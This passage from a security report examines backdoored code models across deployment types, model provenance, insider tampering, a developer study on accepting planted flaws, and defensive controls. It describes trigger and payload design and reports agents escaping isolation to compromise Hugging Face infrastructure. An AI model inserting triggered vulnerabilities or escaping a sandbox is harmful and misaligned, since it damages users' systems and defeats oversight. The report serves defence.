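Nobody appears to have tested the same backdoor in all the common kinds of deployment, so the order in this table, from most to least exposed, is a judgement based on the five factors.

| Deployment | Who could have altered the weights | User code in the context | Can an attacker predict it? | Who checks the output | What the model may do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
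| Editor agent with terminal access and a downloaded model | The original developer or anyone who republished the model | Any file the agent opens | Often, if the project is public | The user, often after the agent has acted | Edit files and run commands |
| Inline completion with a downloaded model | The same people | The code around the cursor, in every request | Often, if the developer publishes code | The developer, within seconds | Nothing |
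| Automated review or repair service | The same people, if the service downloads its model | The files behind each bug report | Often, if the project is public | A reviewer, unless patches merge automatically | Propose changes, sometimes merge them |
| Model fine-tuned in-house | The base model's developer, staff, or an intruder | Private code | Partly for outsiders, easily for insiders | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
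| Vendor-hosted proprietary model | The vendor's staff, an intruder, or the developer of an open-weight base | Whatever the editor sends | The same as for other editor assistants | The user | Anything from nothing to running commands |

Inline completion is highly exposed because the editor sends the user's code with every request. If the trigger is a stable property of that code, such as its formatting style, the model may receive it hundreds of times a day. Developers also usually accept or reject each suggestion quickly, while thinking about the next line. Tran and colleagues assume their attacker can work out a developer's style from public GitHub repositories. They also write that senior engineers prefer autocompletion to agents because it gives them more control. That control protects them only if they read the suggestions closely enough to see the flaw.

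An editor agent is more exposed because it reads more and can act before anyone checks its work. The Kerkoporta experiments showed how quickly this can lead to real damage. Zeng and colleagues describe how a trigger might appear in the user's request, such as the name of an organisation's repository, or in a tool's output, such as the name of a production server. The company's own systems would supply the server name without any action by the attacker, though Zeng and colleagues give this as an illustration, not a test result.

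A short payload can be enough to take over the machine, because one command can download and run a much longer program. Zeng and colleagues note that the popular agent frameworks OpenClaw and Hermes Agent give the model a terminal, network access and credentials by default. But the attacker has to match the harness's command format. One of Zeng and colleagues' altered models produced the exact command in only 40% of cases when they tested it with a format they hadn't prepared it for.

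A repair service gives its model vulnerable code and a bug report, the same inputs used in Mada's Linux experiment. If the project is open source, anyone can read the code and often the bug reports, so an attacker can predict much of the prompt. The main protection is that a patch usually goes through the project's normal review. A service that merges its own patches is among the most exposed deployments.

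A company that fine-tunes a model itself may inherit a backdoor from the base model, and its own staff could add another. An outsider can't read the company's private code but may guess a useful trigger, such as the company's name. Unlike other users, the company can check the base model, the training data and the finished checkpoint, because it has all three.

A vendor-hosted model is the least exposed because an outsider can't upload an altered copy and wait for people to download it. That makes tampering less likely, but nobody has measured how much less. If an attacker did succeed, one altered checkpoint could reach every customer. At 100 million requests a day, a trigger that appears in one request per million would appear 100 times a day. Customers can't inspect the weights, so they depend on the vendor to do it.

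### Whose model is in the editor?

A vendor's proprietary model may be a modified version of someone else's open-weight model. In March 2026, the company that makes the code editor Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2. The company didn't mention in its launch announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a server on their own computer. The request contained a model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor soon confirmed the connection. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

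The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5 as the base model. It also describes how the model, as an agent, can read and edit files, run terminal commands, and search the codebase and the web. The prompt contains information about recent files as well as the user's task. Someone using Composer 2 would therefore have had an editor agent with wide context and broad permissions, without knowing who had trained the base model.

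Windsurf, another code editor, has a similar history. Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) say in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that they trained Windsurf's model on top of "a leading open-source base model", which they don't name. Cursor had released its earlier model, Composer-1, the same day, and Willison noted in a blog post about the Windsurf release, also titled *Introducing SWE-1.5*, that neither company seemed willing to share details of its base model.

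None of this is evidence that Kimi K2.5 or the unnamed model has a backdoor. But users who don't know where a model's weights came from can't judge who might have altered them. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors, so one in the Kimi base could have survived even though Cursor trained the model heavily. One of Cursor's executives said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base.

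In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that such use is widespread but hard to track, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

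Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, not because of a fault found in the weights. The committees are concerned about Chinese influence, but a renamed model is equally hard to trace whichever country it came from.

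Users of open-weight models are directly exposed. Zeng and colleagues point out that the checkpoint these users run is often not the original release. It may be a quantised copy (stored with less precise numbers to save memory), a fine-tuned version or a merger of several models. Each modification gives another person a chance to tamper with the weights.

### Insiders and compromised systems

Keeping a model's weights private prevents outsiders from publishing altered copies, but some employees still need access to change the weights. Zeng and colleagues warn that one of these employees could alter a proprietary model before the company deploys it. Their neuron-editing attack, Lazarus, makes this easier because it doesn't require the computing power of full training, which coworkers might notice.

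An intruder could do the same after taking over an employee's account. Pogorelec reports that, according to Microsoft, a compromised storage system or development pipeline (the automated systems that build, test and release a product) could also provide the necessary access. An attacker who changes the weights after the final tests but before release would avoid those tests.

Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but attackers may still break into the systems users rely on for their models. Zeng and colleagues cite a July incident in which OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during a cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards disabled. The agents compromised parts of the production infrastructure of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues don't say that the agents altered any models there.

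### Do developers notice insecure suggestions?

The share of payloads that people stop is one of the few terms in the formula that researchers have measured. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 professional developers were given three small Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, querying a database and looking up an internet address. Ten developers used a completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed, ten used a generation tool, which wrote code from an English description, and ten had no AI tool.

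Both tools ran a model with about 6 billion weights that the researchers had given a backdoor. Ordinary terms such as "sql query" triggered the backdoor, so participants could activate it without doing anything unusual. The researchers didn't tell them that the tools were unsafe. The table shows the share of participants whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets show the share who got the flaw by accepting the planted suggestion.

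| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Command injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Developers accepted the planted code in 30% to 40% of cases with the completion tool and 70% to 90% with the generation tool. Part of the difference came from how the developers worked. Most people with the completion tool first looked for examples on the web, and if they pasted in a complete one, the tool had nothing to suggest. People with the generation tool usually asked it for the first version, tested whether the code ran and moved on.

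One security expert in the completion group had already chosen a safe encryption mode when an unrelated error appeared. While using the tool to fix the error, the expert accepted ECB, an unsafe mode, without question. A developer fixing an error may pay little attention to a change elsewhere in the same line.

Accepting a payload doesn't always make a program less secure, as the SQL results show. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote a vulnerable query, so the planted flaw probably replaced mistakes that many developers in the generation group would have made themselves. It could still help the attacker, who would know in advance which flaw to look for.

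Oh and colleagues conclude that security experts were not necessarily better at handling the attack. Each participant had four chances to accept a planted flaw. Experts did worse than other developers with the completion tool, where the four experts accepted 9 of 16 flaws and the six others accepted 4 of 24. Experts did better with the generation tool, accepting 11 of 16 while the others accepted 22 of 24. These groups are too small to support any conclusion about expertise, except that it didn't reliably protect people.

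All the percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. A rate of 30%, for example, represents three developers out of ten, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The study also had no group using an AI tool without a backdoor, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the backdoor and how much from developers relying on an AI tool of any kind.

The participants worked on unfamiliar tasks for $12, and some said they had hurried. Neither a colleague nor a static analyser checked their code, though either might at work. The study measures one person's first check. Some code gets no further checks, but a careful team would do more.

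No newer experiment seems to test whether developers notice planted flaws in a modern coding agent's work. The generation group is probably the better comparison, because an agent also writes the first version. But an agent can produce far more code at once. The typical task in a benchmark that the Cursor Research Team took from its own engineers' work required changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks.

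Fast code generation adds to the problem. Teo and colleagues say SWE-1.5 can produce up to 950 tokens a second. If a line of code averages ten tokens, the model could write 181 lines in about two seconds. No one can review code that fast, so users must either stop to read it or accept it unchecked. These figures don't measure how carefully people review the code.

### Matching the controls to the risk

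Each control reduces some of the five factors and leaves others unchanged.

| Control | What it reduces | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoints | The number of people who could alter the weights unnoticed | Show that the weights were clean when somebody signed them |
| Comparison with the declared base | The chance that an unexplained edit goes unnoticed | Reliably distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one |
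| Tests on the team's own projects | The attacker's advantage from predicting the team's code | Cover conditions that arise only later |
| Code review and static analysis | The share of vulnerable code that nobody stops | Undo a command that has already run |
| Isolated execution | The damage an agent's commands can do | Make the code it writes secure |
| Restricted network access | Data theft and downloads of malicious programs | Stop an agent from deleting files it can change |
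| Approval of consequential actions | What the model may do unaided | Help when the user approves without reading |

None of these controls reduces the amount of user code in the context. A team could configure its editor to send less, which would leave fewer places for a trigger, but the assistant's suggestions would get worse because they depend on that code.

### Checking where the weights came from

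Mada advises teams to treat downloaded models and adapters like any other untrusted software package, and to prefer signed weights with a traceable history. A digital signature lets users check that a file is the one a particular key holder signed. If somebody later alters the checkpoint on a hosting site, the check fails.

A model's signature can't show whether the signer is honest. In Tran and colleagues' example, Eve could sign the backdoored model she publishes, and Alice would receive exactly the file Eve intended. If an insider altered a proprietary model before the company signed it, the altered model would also have a valid signature. A signature is therefore most useful to someone who trusts the original developer but not everyone who has handled the file since.

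Comparing the weights with those of the declared base model can reveal a change that a signature would not. Microsoft recommends this check before deployment and after each update. However, it is better at detecting a few large edits, such as those of Lazarus, than backdoors created by fine-tuning.

The comparison also requires the publisher to name the right base model. A customer who knew only what Cursor said when it launched Composer 2 wouldn't have known which model to compare it with, and couldn't have downloaded Composer 2's weights anyway. Zeng and colleagues suggest that companies ask vendors for the base model, a list of modifications and evidence of any audit. They add that popularity is not evidence that a model is safe.

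OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes this kind of threat in its Top 10 risks for applications built on language models. According to Mada, the relevant entries are LLM03, on the supply chain, and LLM04, on data and model poisoning. NIST's taxonomy also covers poisoned data and models, but its advice to publish hashes of datasets has the same limit as signing. A company can't determine whether a particular checkpoint is safe from OWASP's categories or NIST's definitions.

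CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced recommendations from agencies in five countries for organisations that run AI systems developed elsewhere. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, more recent advice from the US National Security Agency and its partners treats training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as parts of the supply chain. A company that checks only the model file could miss an attack through any of the other parts.

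### Testing on the team's own code

If the attacker chose a trigger that a team's code already contains, the team can test for the backdoor without guessing the trigger. It can run the model on its own repositories, with the folder names, copyright lines and formatting that its developers normally use. A general benchmark is unlikely to include these details. Mada similarly recommends testing in the contexts that an attacker would most want to target.

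The team would give the same tasks to the downloaded model and a trusted original, then compare how often each one writes vulnerable code. If the trigger appears in 2% of tasks, the number of tasks needed for a 95% chance of including it at least once is

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148$$

One vulnerable output would be weak evidence of a backdoor, since clean models also make mistakes. A test of 500 tasks would include the trigger about ten times. The team could then change the project's name or formatting and rerun the tasks that had suspicious outputs. If the flaws consistently disappear, one of those details may have triggered them.

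Customers of a hosted model can also run this test, because it doesn't require the weights. However, they may have no original model for comparison, and the vendor could replace the model the day after the test. Testing on current projects can't rule out a trigger that appears later, such as a date or the name of a future client. The test also works only if a person or tool recognises the flaws.

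### Reviewing what the model writes

Code review and static analysis can catch a flaw whether it comes from a backdoor, an ordinary model error or a person, so they are worth using even if a team thinks tampering is unlikely. But analysers differ in what they can find. In *Poison with Style*, CodeShield missed three of the types of flaw that CodeQL flagged, so a clean report from one analyser is not strong evidence that the code is secure.

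Reviewers can concentrate on places where a small mistake would do the most damage, such as login checks, database queries and file access. They also need to check whether the requested change works and what else changed. In Mada's experiment, the only sign of the backdoor was an extra line.

Some teams use an AI model to review code. If the same backdoored model writes and reviews the code, its trigger may be present both times. A model from a different developer would be less likely to have the same backdoor, but it might still miss some of the same flaws. No experiment described here measures how well either arrangement works against a backdoor that ordinary code triggers.

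### Limiting what an agent can do

Reviewing an agent's finished code can't stop a harmful command that the agent has already run. For agents, the most useful controls limit the damage even when nobody knows that the model has a backdoor. For example, a payload can't steal passwords that the agent has no access to. Zeng and colleagues recommend denying the agent access to credentials, sensitive files and production systems unless it needs them.

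Microsoft also recommends running the agent's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. If the sandbox contains only a copy of the project, a payload that deletes files destroys only that copy. But sandboxing doesn't protect against a missing security check, because the developer will eventually move the agent's changes into the real project, where an attacker can still exploit the flaw.

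Sandboxes can also fail, as the July incident at OpenAI showed. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on making sandboxes harder to escape. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is voluntary and intended for companies that test the most advanced models. Developers who use agents in their editors face a related problem, but the guidance wasn't written for them.

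Restricting outbound network traffic stops a short command from fetching a longer malicious program and makes it harder to send stolen data out. Many coding tasks need some access, for example to install packages, so a team would normally allow only approved sites. Mada notes that many organisations analyse code on networks with no outside connection. Even there, a backdoored model could put a vulnerability into software that the organisation later releases.

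Human approval is useful for actions with serious consequences, such as running commands, changing permissions or sending data. How much it helps depends on how often people refuse a harmful request. Suppose a backdoored agent tries to run a harmful command in 1% of tasks. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If users block 90% of those commands, the chance falls to about 10%, which is a large improvement but still too high if one command could expose every customer's data. Users who see dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them, and would then block fewer of the harmful ones.

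Vendors have a reason to ask for approval less often, because interruptions make agents slower and less convenient. Cognition, which develops Windsurf, says it trained SWE-1.6 to rely less on the terminal, partly so that users wouldn't have to keep accepting commands. This could improve security if the model reads files with a narrow tool instead of a terminal that can do almost anything, but it could also give users fewer chances to notice a harmful action. The effect on security depends on what the remaining tools can do without approval.

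Zeng and colleagues also advise logging an agent's commands, file changes and network connections. A log can show which files the agent changed and which credentials the team needs to replace, although it doesn't prevent the first harmful command. It also gives investigators the context in which that command appeared, so they can rerun the task and look for the trigger.
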